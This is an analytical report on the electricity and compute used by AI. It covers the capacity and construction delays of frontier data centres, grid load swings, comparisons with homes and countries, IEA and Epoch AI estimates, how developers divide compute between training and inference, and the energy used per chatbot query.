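The power trend is based on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by exceeding its own previous record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes within their likely errors, the estimated annual growth factor ranged from 1.5 to 2.9. Its projections for 2028 include three new record-holders, each with about half the power that the trend predicts. If they are finished on time and nothing larger is built, the record will double only about every 20 months. Construction plans that far ahead are unreliable, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

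### Announced, built and used

The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list is Fairwater Wisconsin, which is projected to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. By July 2026 it had one operational building, with 369 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Epoch AI's earlier *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW from four buildings by late 2027, but Microsoft has since redesigned the site to have eleven buildings. With the usual overhead factor of 1.2, the new total would be about 2.7 GW, which is both smaller and later than the 2025 projection.

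Stargate as a whole should pass 9 GW by 2029, but its US sites had only 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, all of it in Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Oracle said that same month that 200 MW was operational there. Both figures are for the same two buildings, but Oracle's is lower because it excludes cooling and other overhead.

Adding up announcements can also count some capacity twice. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft made a deal with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW site. A total that included both the old plan and the new ones would overstate planned capacity by hundreds of megawatts.

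SpaceX's plans are the most ambitious. The company reported 1.7 GW of computing capacity at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), and is aiming for about 13 GW in 2027. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel of SemiAnalysis report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* (2026) that 3.6 GW is under construction. They think the target is possible because they have identified sites for more than 9 GW. They may be right, since xAI has built unusually fast before, but most of the 13 GW does not exist yet.

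Many proposals elsewhere are at an even earlier stage. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for data centres of more than 100 MW in the first half of 2026. In Texas, the governor has ordered an audit of every data-centre project that wants a grid connection. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* cites a BloombergNEF estimate that the audit affects nearly 50 GW of projects, about a fifth of the US pipeline.

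Sites already under construction also slip, usually by months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when several sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power. Judging by Epoch's later estimates and default overheads, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026 instead of January, Colossus 2 by June instead of February, and Abilene around November instead of July. Prometheus was due in May, but its 676 MW of IT power would still leave it below 1 GW.

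A finished building may also stand idle. Stargate Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. With all eight buildings running at the typical load factor of 60–80%, Abilene would average about 690–920 MW. Published descriptions often don't distinguish capacity from use. For example, Epoch AI's overview describes Colossus 2 as "drawing 1,246 MW", but that figure is the capacity of its computing hardware, not its measured use.

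### Why a gigawatt campus is not a gigawatt training run

At 40% utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, all the chips in Abilene could do the computation for Grok 4's training in about a week. A training run that used the whole site for 100 days would be about 14 times as large as Grok 4's. No such run can have finished yet, because the site has been at full capacity for little more than a month. OpenAI also has many other uses for the chips.

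Companies use these data centres for experiments and for serving customers as well as for final training runs. They can divide a site between many jobs, even when a single network connects all its servers. They also share sites. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use Colossus 2 alongside SpaceX itself, and OpenAI and Microsoft probably share Fairwater Wisconsin. The contracts are often secret, so outsiders may know roughly how many chips a building contains without knowing who uses them, or for what.

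The company using a data centre can also change. xAI built Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of the site's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The site's power capacity is therefore a poor measure of how much training xAI now does. A training run can use more power than the largest site can supply if developers link several sites, though this is still uncommon.

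### Sudden swings in load

How a company divides a site between training and serving users affects the grid as well as the size of its training runs. In a large run, thousands of chips work in sync, alternating between calculating at close to full power and exchanging results. Many of them draw less power while they wait for the exchange. If a fault stops the run, the power draw of nearly all the chips can fall at once. Power use for serving users tends to be smoother from second to second because requests arrive at different times.

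Power draw swung by tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3.1 405B, on a cluster that probably peaked at about 28 MW. The Abilene site could draw about 40 times as much. If one synchronised job filled the site, proportional swings would reach hundreds of megawatts, like a power station switching on and off. Running several unrelated jobs would make this less likely, since they would rarely all pause at once.

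Gas turbines, which supply some of the largest sites, cannot comfortably follow such fast changes. Batteries can absorb them by charging when the chips pause and discharging when the chips restart, which keeps demand on the turbines or the grid closer to the average. How fast a battery can deliver energy matters more here than how much it stores, because covering a 200 MW swing for ten seconds takes only about 0.6 MWh. Operators can also make the chips do useless arithmetic during pauses, which keeps the load steady but wastes electricity.

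By May 2025, Colossus 1 had 168 Tesla Megapack batteries with a combined output of 324 MW, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 278 MW that March and 340 MW in July, so the batteries could briefly have carried most or all of the computing load. Colossus 2 also has batteries. Batteries can also keep a site running through a short power cut, so their size is not a reliable measure of how much its power draw swings.

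A fault on the grid can cause a much larger drop in demand than a pause in training. Data Center World reports that data centres with nearly 4 GW of capacity switched to backup power when a transmission line tripped on the network run by PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States. Their actual demand was presumably lower, but grid operators must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and losing that many customers at once leaves them with a sudden surplus.

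## How AI's electricity use compares with homes and countries

News stories often convert an AI data centre's power into a number of homes. The average American home uses about 29 kWh of electricity a day, according to Ostrovsky. That is a continuous draw of 1.2 kW, so a data centre that drew 1 GW all year would use as much electricity as roughly 830,000 American homes. Homes elsewhere use much less, and no data centre draws its full power all year.

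### Which homes

The year of the data hardly affects the result. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* gives 10,791 kWh per residential customer for 2022, which would make it 810,000 homes. Location matters far more:

| Average home in | Electricity per year | Average power | Homes matched by a constant 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 14,774 kWh | 1.69 kW | 590,000 |
| United States | 10,600 kWh | 1.21 kW | 830,000 |
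| Hawaii | 6,178 kWh | 0.71 kW | 1.4 million |
| Ireland | about 4,600 kWh | 0.53 kW | 1.9 million |
| The world | about 3,100 kWh | 0.35 kW | 2.8 million |

The figures for the two states cover only the electricity that homes buy. Rooftop solar is common in Hawaii, where the average household consumed 7,976 kWh in 2020 but bought only 6,446 kWh.

According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, homes used 28% of the country's 33 TWh of metered electricity in 2025, or about 9.2 TWh. A constant 1 GW load uses 8.76 TWh a year, nearly as much as all of Ireland's roughly two million homes.

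The world average is much rougher. It is based on the assumptions that homes use a quarter of the world's electricity and that there are 2.3 billion households. Either could be off by 10% or more, but the average would still be far below the American one.

A gigawatt can therefore equal the electricity use of 600,000 homes or nearly three million, depending on the country, so a comparison with homes is nearly meaningless unless it specifies the country.

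### Capacity, peaks and averages

A more serious problem is comparing a data centre's capacity with the average use of homes. At a load factor of 70%, a site with 1 GW of total facility power averages 700 MW, which equals the average use of 580,000 American homes. The usual figure of 830,000 homes treats capacity as average use and is 43% too high. If the gigawatt refers to IT power, cooling and other overhead must be added. With a PUE of 1.2, the site would average 840 MW, or about 700,000 homes.

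The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* equates the annual electricity use of a 100 MW data centre with that of 100,000 households. This is too many for American homes, since even at full power all year the site would use 876 GWh, enough for about 83,000 of them. The comparison works well for households that use less electricity. At 48% of capacity, the IEA's average for all data centres, the site would use 420 GWh a year, or 4,200 kWh for each of the 100,000 households, which is a little less than the average Irish home uses.

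Homes' electricity use also peaks at certain times of day. With the load factor of 30–40% that Bertolacini and colleagues give for homes, an American home that averages 1.2 kW peaks at 3–4 kW. A utility needs enough power stations and cables to meet peak demand, and for that purpose a 1 GW data centre is equivalent to only 250,000–330,000 homes. For annual consumption, averages are the right measure for both homes and data centres.

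Comparing a data centre's peak demand with households' average use exaggerates how many homes the data centre is equivalent to. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) compares peaks instead. It projects that by 2027 a single server rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak demand as 65 households. Comparing the rack's peak with the households' average use would raise that number to roughly 160–220.

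The best-known national comparison also uses peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak of 31 GW and well above the peaks of the Netherlands (19 GW) and New Zealand (7 GW). It multiplied the number of each chip sold by the five largest makers since 2022 by that chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling.

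This compares maximums fairly, but New York actually reaches its peak on hot summer days, whereas the world's AI chips never all run at full power at once. Some of the chips sold late in the year were probably not yet installed in a data center. The multiplier may also be slightly high. It implies a PUE of about 1.4, and using 1.2 would reduce the total to about 25 GW.

### Grok 4 and the town of 4,000

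Ostrovsky writes that training the final version of Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The claim is correct if "energy" means all energy, but many readers will probably take it to mean home electricity.

The training figure is 310 GWh of electricity. To convert this into the population of a town, Epoch AI divides total US energy consumption, 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year, by 340 million people. That gives about 81,000 kWh per person, so 310 GWh equals a year's energy use for about 3,800 people. The 81,000 kWh includes petrol, jet fuel, gas for heating, and the fuel that factories burn. An American's share of household electricity is only about 4,300 kWh a year.

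| What the comparison counts | Use per year | What 310 GWh would cover for a year |
|---|---|---|
| All energy, per person | 81,000 kWh | 3,800 people |
| All electricity, including offices and factories, per person | about 12,000 kWh | about 25,000 people |
| Household electricity, per home | 10,791 kWh | 29,000 homes, or about 70,000 people |

The same estimate for Grok 4 could thus be compared to a town of 70,000 instead of the "town of 4,000". The broad comparison is better for judging how much training adds to a society's total energy use, while the household comparison is more useful for judging what else the electricity could have supplied.

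Another problem with the broad comparison is that it understates training's energy use. The national total includes all the fuel that goes into power stations, even the energy lost as heat, while the 310 GWh includes only the electricity produced. Grok 4's data centre ran mainly on gas turbines. If they turned 35–40% of the gas's energy into electricity, the training required roughly 800–900 GWh of fuel, about as much energy as 10,000 Americans use in a year.

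All these equivalents inherit the uncertainty in the 310 GWh. The earlier range of 220–600 GWh corresponds to about 20,000–56,000 homes for a year.

Comparisons with the annual electricity use of homes or countries spread a training run's consumption over a year, although the run lasts only a few months. Grok 4's training probably drew an average of 130–260 MW, as much power as 110,000–215,000 American homes.

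### How the IEA arrives at a world total

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average of 55 GW, about half of what Japan uses. It was 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives as 28,600 TWh. The IEA often rounds this share to 1.5%. Data-centre use grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%.

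No one collects meter readings from all the world's data centres, so the IEA estimates their electricity use from the equipment inside them, using an approach that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed over two decades. The main input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, which comes from market research firms. The model estimates how many servers are in use by adding up past shipments and subtracting servers that have reached the end of their working lives. It adds storage drives and network equipment in a similar way.

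The next step is to estimate how much power each server draws on average:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Utilisation here means the share of available computing resources in use, not the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s. Maximum power is the most a server draws in operation, which can be well below its official rating. A server that draws 10 kW at most and 2 kW when idle would average 6.8 kW at 60% utilisation, or about 60 MWh over a year.

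Finally, the model multiplies by PUE, which it sets separately for each region and for three types of data centre. The example server would account for 67 MWh in the largest cloud companies' own facilities, where PUE averaged 1.13 in 2025, and 113 MWh in a data centre that an ordinary company runs for itself, where the average was 1.89.

The model puts installed capacity in 2025 at 82 GW for IT equipment, or 114 GW including cooling and other overhead, with average utilization of 48%. The capacity figures exclude empty space in half-filled buildings.

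This method relies on counting servers, which is easier than measuring their electricity use, but many of its other inputs are assumptions. The IEA takes the servers' lifetimes, power draw and utilisation from US estimates and applies them worldwide. If servers in China are idle more often than American ones, the estimate for China will be too high.

Company reports offer only a partial check. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used about a quarter of the world total in 2024, or 110 TWh. The IEA estimated Amazon's part of that sum from the company's water use.

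### Where data centres weigh most

The world average hides large differences between countries:

| Place | Data-centre electricity, 2025 | Share of all electricity | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 485 TWh | 1.7% | 60 kWh |
| United States | 224 TWh | about 5% | 660 kWh |
| China | 117 TWh | about 1% | 80 kWh |
| Ireland | 7.7 TWh | 23% | 1,400 kWh |

The United States accounts for 46% of the world's data-centre electricity use. An earlier IEA analysis found that US data centres used about ten times as much electricity per person as those in any other region. Ireland, which the IEA counts as part of Europe, uses twice as much per person as the United States.

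Ireland also has unusually good data because the CSO uses metered consumption rather than modelled estimates. Its records don't label data centres, however, so statisticians identify them by searching for known operators' names and investigating the largest customers. They may have missed some smaller data centres.

Irish data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, nearly as much as the 28% used by all Irish homes. They accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in consumption over that decade. In 2025 their use rose by 10%, while all other customers' use rose by 2%.

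Most of this growth probably had little to do with AI chatbots, since data centres' share had already reached 18% in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only that November. Ireland is better evidence of how a concentration of large data centres affects a small country's electricity use. Its data centres drew an average of about 875 MW in 2025, which is within the range that Stargate Abilene alone would average at a typical load factor. The same load is a much smaller share of total electricity use in Texas.

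### Reconciling 30 GW with 155 TWh

The IEA also estimates electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of servers with AI chips. It expects this use to more than triple between 2025 and 2030, to around 465 TWh, which implies a little under 155 TWh in 2025. That would be about a third of all data-centre electricity and 0.5% of the world's total. The IEA reports 50% growth in 2025, so the 2024 figure must have been about 100 TWh.

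Epoch AI's 30 GW would use 263 TWh if it ran at full power all year, about 70% more than the IEA's figure. Two adjustments remove most of this gap.

Epoch AI's total is for the end of the year, and many of the chips weren't yet installed in January. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 15 to 30 GW, it averaged 15 ÷ ln 2 = 21.6 GW over the year. Similarly, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, expected AI data centres to need about 21 GW in 2025, up from 4.3 GW in 2023 (*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

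The other adjustment is for the typical load factor of 60–80%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end capacity, always at full power | 30 GW × 8,760 hours | 263 TWh |
| Average capacity during the year | 21.6 GW × 8,760 hours | 190 TWh |
| Adjusted for load factor | × 0.6 to 0.8 | 114–152 TWh |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres | 465 TWh ÷ slightly more than 3 | just under 155 TWh |

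After these adjustments, the IEA's figure is slightly higher than one would expect from Epoch AI's. The assumed growth rate could explain this. If capacity grew by 50% in 2025, as the IEA estimates consumption did, it averaged 24.7 GW, which implies electricity use of 130–173 TWh. The IEA's figure is near the middle of that range.

Differences in definition could move the result either way. The IEA counts whole data centres, so its total presumably includes ordinary servers and storage that share a building with AI chips. Epoch AI counts only the chips and the equipment that supports them, but it includes chips in places the IEA wouldn't call AI-focused. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller chipmakers, although it doubts they would make a meaningful difference.

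Applying the IEA's 48% average load factor for all data centres to 21.6 GW would give only 91 TWh a year. Either the IEA assumes a much higher load factor for AI sites than for other data centres, or its AI-focused category includes a lot of equipment that Epoch AI leaves out.

A narrower definition of AI gives a lower total. Carbon Brief cites a report prepared for the IEA that attributes 5–15% of data centres' power use in recent years to AI. Applied to 2024, that share would be 21–62 TWh, compared with about 100 TWh for AI-focused data centres. AI's share has been rising quickly, so timing may explain some of the difference. AI-focused data centres can also do work that isn't AI.

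The IEA and Epoch AI figures are therefore compatible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. Both organisations start from the number of chips or servers sold and assume how much power each one uses. If AI chips spend more time idle than either assumes, both figures are too high.

### AI's share of US electricity

Ostrovsky estimated in July 2026 that AI accounts for "only a few percent" of US electricity use, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting. According to the IEA's figures, all US data centres together used 224 TWh in 2025, about 5% of the national total of a little over 4,000 TWh. AI's share was lower, because many of those data centres were doing ordinary computing.

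Epoch AI's chip count gives a rough estimate of AI's share. If between half and three-quarters of the 30 GW was in the United States, and the load factor was 70%, AI was using electricity at a rate of 90–140 TWh a year by the end of 2025, or 2–3% of US consumption.

A few months earlier, in August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI gave a much lower estimate of US capacity for AI, around 5 GW, according to the American Public Power Association. At the same load factor, that capacity would use about 31 TWh a year, less than 1% of US electricity consumption. Capacity can't have tripled between August and December, so the two estimates must differ in method or in what they include.

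The IEA's figures support the higher estimate. If the US share of AI-focused consumption is the same as its share of all data-centre consumption, its AI-focused sites used about 70 TWh in 2025. Even at full power all year, 5 GW would have supplied only 44 TWh.

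## How AI developers divide compute between experiments, training and use

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only a small part of a frontier developer's compute. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024. About 7% went to final training runs, perhaps a quarter to serving users (inference), and the remaining two-thirds or so to experiments and other research. In 2025, inference rose to about half of OpenAI's compute spending. It may now account for more than half across the industry, but nobody has published the data needed to settle this.

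### Final runs as a share of research spending

The best evidence on final training runs comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI study of three developers. Epoch AI had already estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. Developers rarely disclose how they use their compute, so it was hard to know whether this was typical. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and disclosed their spending on research compute in their listing documents. Both companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of their final runs.

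They took the FLOP for each model, including post-training, and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For nearly all the models, the cost estimates assume Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. Utilisation and prices weren't known, so the estimates use 50,000 simulated combinations. In most of these, utilisation in pretraining was 15–35% and a chip-hour cost $1.50–3.00. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, and between $1.2 million and $5.6 million across those ranges.

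Developers pay for training some months before they release a model, so the study compared each period's spending with the models released a quarter later.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

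MiniMax's share is very uncertain because much of it depends on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. That figure is too low because the $141 million still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers only computing services from other companies, not the hardware it runs itself.

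The study also gives two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The same amount of reinforcement learning would take more than twice as much chip time at the midpoint of the lower range as at the midpoint of the higher one, which would raise the final runs' share.

The main finding would probably hold despite all of these problems. For final runs to make up half of research spending, they would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, four times at Z.ai and five times at OpenAI. The differences between the companies are much less certain. MiniMax's higher share fits the theory that followers need fewer experiments than leaders, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

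OpenAI's 10% is not a safe assumption for every frontier developer. If the estimated 310 GWh for Grok 4 were a tenth of xAI's research electricity, the total would be 3.1 TWh, about as much as Colossus 1, then xAI's main site, could have used in a year running constantly at full power. Either xAI put a larger share of its compute into the final run than OpenAI did, or the Grok 4 estimate is too high.

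### Why shares of spending, FLOP and electricity differ

A developer that rents chips pays for them by the hour, whether or not they do useful work. Experiments tend to waste more of that time than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix bugs, and chips sit idle between tests. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys less computation than a dollar spent on final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of a developer's FLOP than of its spending.

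Electricity should usually come somewhere in between, since a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one but still draws a lot. In this hypothetical example, final runs take 10 of every 100 chip-hours, and all chips are the same type and price:

| Measure | Final runs | Other research | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 10 chip-hours | 90 chip-hours | 10% |
| Electricity, if chips average 75% and 60% of peak power | 7.5 | 54 | 12% |
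| FLOP, if utilisation is 40% and 20% | 4 | 18 | 18% |

Developers use several types of chip at different prices, so spending can be a poor guide to electricity use. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in the year and that it relies more on cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. OpenAI's estimate of its competitor's capacity could also be wrong.

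A training run that uses a small share of a year's compute can still require a very large data centre. If a final run takes 10% of a year's research chip-hours but lasts three months, it occupies 40% of the research chips during that time. The size of the final run is therefore a better guide to the cluster a developer needs than to its annual electricity use.

### OpenAI's capacity and spending

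OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It gave the figures in gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted them to H100-equivalents using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at year-end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
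| H100-equivalents at year-end | 0.1 million | 0.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Cloud compute spending | | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Research compute | | about $5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Remainder, mainly inference | | about $2 billion | about $8 billion |

OpenAI did not say whether the gigawatts include cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they refer to IT power. If they do and PUE was 1.2–1.4, the facilities could draw 2.3–2.7 GW in total at the end of 2025.

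The spending figures provide a partial check on the power figures. Dividing OpenAI's cloud bill by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. For 2024, the two methods differ more, giving about 510,000 and 380,000 respectively, though the margins of error overlap.

OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by about 60% in 2025, while the rest of its compute spending grew more than fourfold. The exact growth of the rest is uncertain because the 2024 figure comes from subtracting one rough number from another. But spending on inference clearly grew much faster than spending on research, and its share of the total rose from roughly a quarter to a half.

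This probably leaves out the computers that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's high estimate is that these could increase OpenAI's total compute by about 25%. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave 25% as the likely figure and 50% as the upper bound. Adding 25%, all of it inference, would raise inference's share for 2025 from 50% to 60%.

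Compute is only part of a company's total spending. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Less than half of that was for cloud compute. Compute accounted for about $8 billion of OpenAI's research budget of about $19 billion, so counting the whole budget as compute would more than double the figure for research compute.

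OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That figure doesn't separate research from inference. OpenAI's listing documents may eventually give that breakdown, but the company filed them confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In late October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the listing was now expected in 2027.

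### Anthropic and Google

Research and training took most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI. By Epoch's figures, running Claude through other companies' cloud services took about 10% of Anthropic's compute and brought in 20–25% of its inference revenue. If the rest of its inference needed as much compute per dollar of revenue, inference took roughly 40–50% of Anthropic's total compute.

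The balance has probably shifted since then. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public in October 2026, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue rose faster, from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) calculated from the filing that Anthropic had just over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. In the first half of 2025, it had 50 cents.

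These totals don't show how much of the compute went to inference for customers. If that inference cost 20% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, it took 36% of compute spending, and if it cost 40%, it took 73%. It can't have cost much more than half of revenue, because that would have exceeded Anthropic's entire compute bill. Inference could easily have passed research by mid-2026, but the totals don't prove that it had.

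Google DeepMind probably still used more compute for research than for inference at the end of 2025, though the evidence is weak. Alphabet's accounts include a category of expenses that is mainly shared AI research. Epoch AI estimates from these expenses that DeepMind had roughly 1 million H100-equivalents for research, out of an estimated 1.6 million in total. The research figure depends on guesses about how much of the expense was for compute and how much Google pays for its own chips, and the total could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

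SpaceX's spending would be harder to interpret, even with a breakdown. The company rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so part of the computing it pays for is used for their research and inference.

### Has the balance shifted from training to inference?

Two well-known statements about the whole industry seem to conflict. In August 2025, Epoch AI wrote in a summary of its work with EPRI that AI power demand was split "roughly equally between training, experiments, and inference". In April 2026, the IEA wrote that the balance of AI's energy consumption had "already shifted decisively from training to inference".

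The statements divide compute differently. Epoch AI and EPRI use three categories, two of which are research, so their split gives research two-thirds and inference one-third. The IEA names only training and inference, and doesn't say where experiments belong. That could decide whether its claim is true, as OpenAI's spending shows:

| OpenAI's compute spending | Final runs | Other research | Inference |
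|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7% | 67% | 26% |
| 2025, if final runs were still 10% of research | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 2025, with 25% added for Microsoft | 4% | 36% | 60% |

OpenAI already used much more compute for inference than for final training runs in 2024. If training includes all research, the two uses were about even in 2025, or inference was moderately ahead.

The equal split also fits this table poorly. It gives training a third of the total, while OpenAI's final runs took well under a tenth. Epoch AI and EPRI may have counted large training runs for unreleased models as training. The split also describes power demand, not spending, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

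Neither statement comes with much evidence. Epoch AI's summary gives the equal split in one sentence, without data. The IEA lists its claim among its key takeaways, with no figure or citation beside it. Elsewhere the IEA reports that major AI providers had about three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. This is good evidence that people are using AI more, but electricity use may not have grown as much, because the energy needed for a given task has been falling fast.

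The IEA also calculates that 10 billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, only about 2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. It infers that most planned capacity must be for something else, such as training, video generation or agents, and notes that the companies that disclose energy per query haven't said how they will divide that capacity. Inference may still dominate if uses such as video generation and agents take enough electricity, but the IEA has no breakdown that would show this.

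The industry as a whole could also divide its compute differently from the leading developers, which probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommenders and other established products. If frontier developers had 45% of the world's compute and used half of it for inference, and everyone else used 80% of theirs for inference, inference would take about two-thirds of the total. The 80% is only an assumption, but with it, the IEA could be right about AI as a whole even if OpenAI divided its compute evenly.

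The two statements are also eight months apart, and inference was growing quickly during that time. Inference could therefore plausibly account for most compute by 2026, especially if all kinds of AI are counted. The published evidence does not support the word "decisively" unless training means only final runs.

### Inference that is part of training

Even with complete data, compute would be hard to divide neatly into training and inference, because developers now run models in order to train them. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates answers as part of its training, and generating them is inference.

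Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every answer the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If it discards three out of every four answers, that share rises to 57%. Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic, because chips work less efficiently when they generate one token at a time. If utilisation were 5% during generation and 30% during training, generation would take two-thirds of the chip time even if the developer kept every answer.

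Synthetic data has a similar effect. A developer may use one model to generate text and then train another model on it. Generating a trillion tokens with a model that has 200 billion active parameters would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on those tokens would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so generating the data would take more compute than training on it.

Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run, but synthetic data generation as other research. If a developer stopped preparing worked solutions in advance and instead had the model write them during reinforcement learning, it would appear to spend more on final runs, even though its chips might be doing nearly the same work as before.

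The IEA defines inference as "the day-to-day use of deployed AI models", which seems to exclude both kinds of work. Classifying chips by the calculations they perform would include both and give a higher figure for inference. For example, if a developer divided its chip time evenly between research and customers, and 40% of the research time went to generating text, its chips would spend 70% of their time running models but only 50% serving customers.

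For grid planners, the type of calculation matters as well as its purpose. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips working in sync, usually at one site. Developers can more easily spread inference over many sites. This is probably also true of much of the inference in reinforcement learning, since the model can write different answers on different machines. But those machines need regular updates to the model's parameters, so they can't be as independent as machines that only serve customers.

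## How much electricity chatbots and AI agents use

A typical text prompt to a chatbot uses roughly 0.3 Wh of electricity, about as much as a microwave oven uses in a second. An AI agent that writes software uses far more per task, but estimates range from a few watt-hours to several hundred. Part of that range reflects real differences between tasks and models, and much of the rest comes from differences in what researchers counted and how busy their machines were.

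### What happens when a model answers

A language model handles a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together and stores intermediate results for each in the chip's memory. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip fetches the model's active parameters and the stored results for all the earlier text from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

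Operators reduce this waste by batching. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of many users' answers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the effect on a server with two Nvidia GPUs running a 27-billion-parameter model. When the server worked on one maths problem at a time, it used about 30 joules per output token (3,600 joules make 1 Wh). When it wrote up to about 20 chat answers at once, it used 0.92 joules per token, 32 times less. The GPUs together drew a little over 800 W in both cases.

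The paper attributes only a 3.2-fold saving to batching. That figure compares 16 chat requests per second with one per second, and at one per second the server was already producing about eight times as many tokens as it did when working on a single problem.

A benchmark that runs one prompt at a time can greatly overstate how much electricity the same prompt would use in a busy commercial service, which processes many prompts together in a batch. Batching has limits, because each answer in progress takes up memory and larger batches can make every user wait longer.

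### Model size and length of answer

A model's electricity use depends more on how many parameters it uses for each token than on how many it has in total. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran several open models on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and limited the answers to 25 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, which uses all its parameters for every token, used 4.91 Wh per query. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, used 1.84 Wh. Both figures are very high for such short answers, presumably because the test used a large machine inefficiently, but the models can still be compared.

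Answer length can matter even more. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that models wrote 6,988 tokens on average when they reasoned through problems and 717 in ordinary conversation. Fortune (2025) reported an extreme case from the AI Energy Score project. A slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 used 50 Wh to answer 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on, a roughly 150-fold difference.

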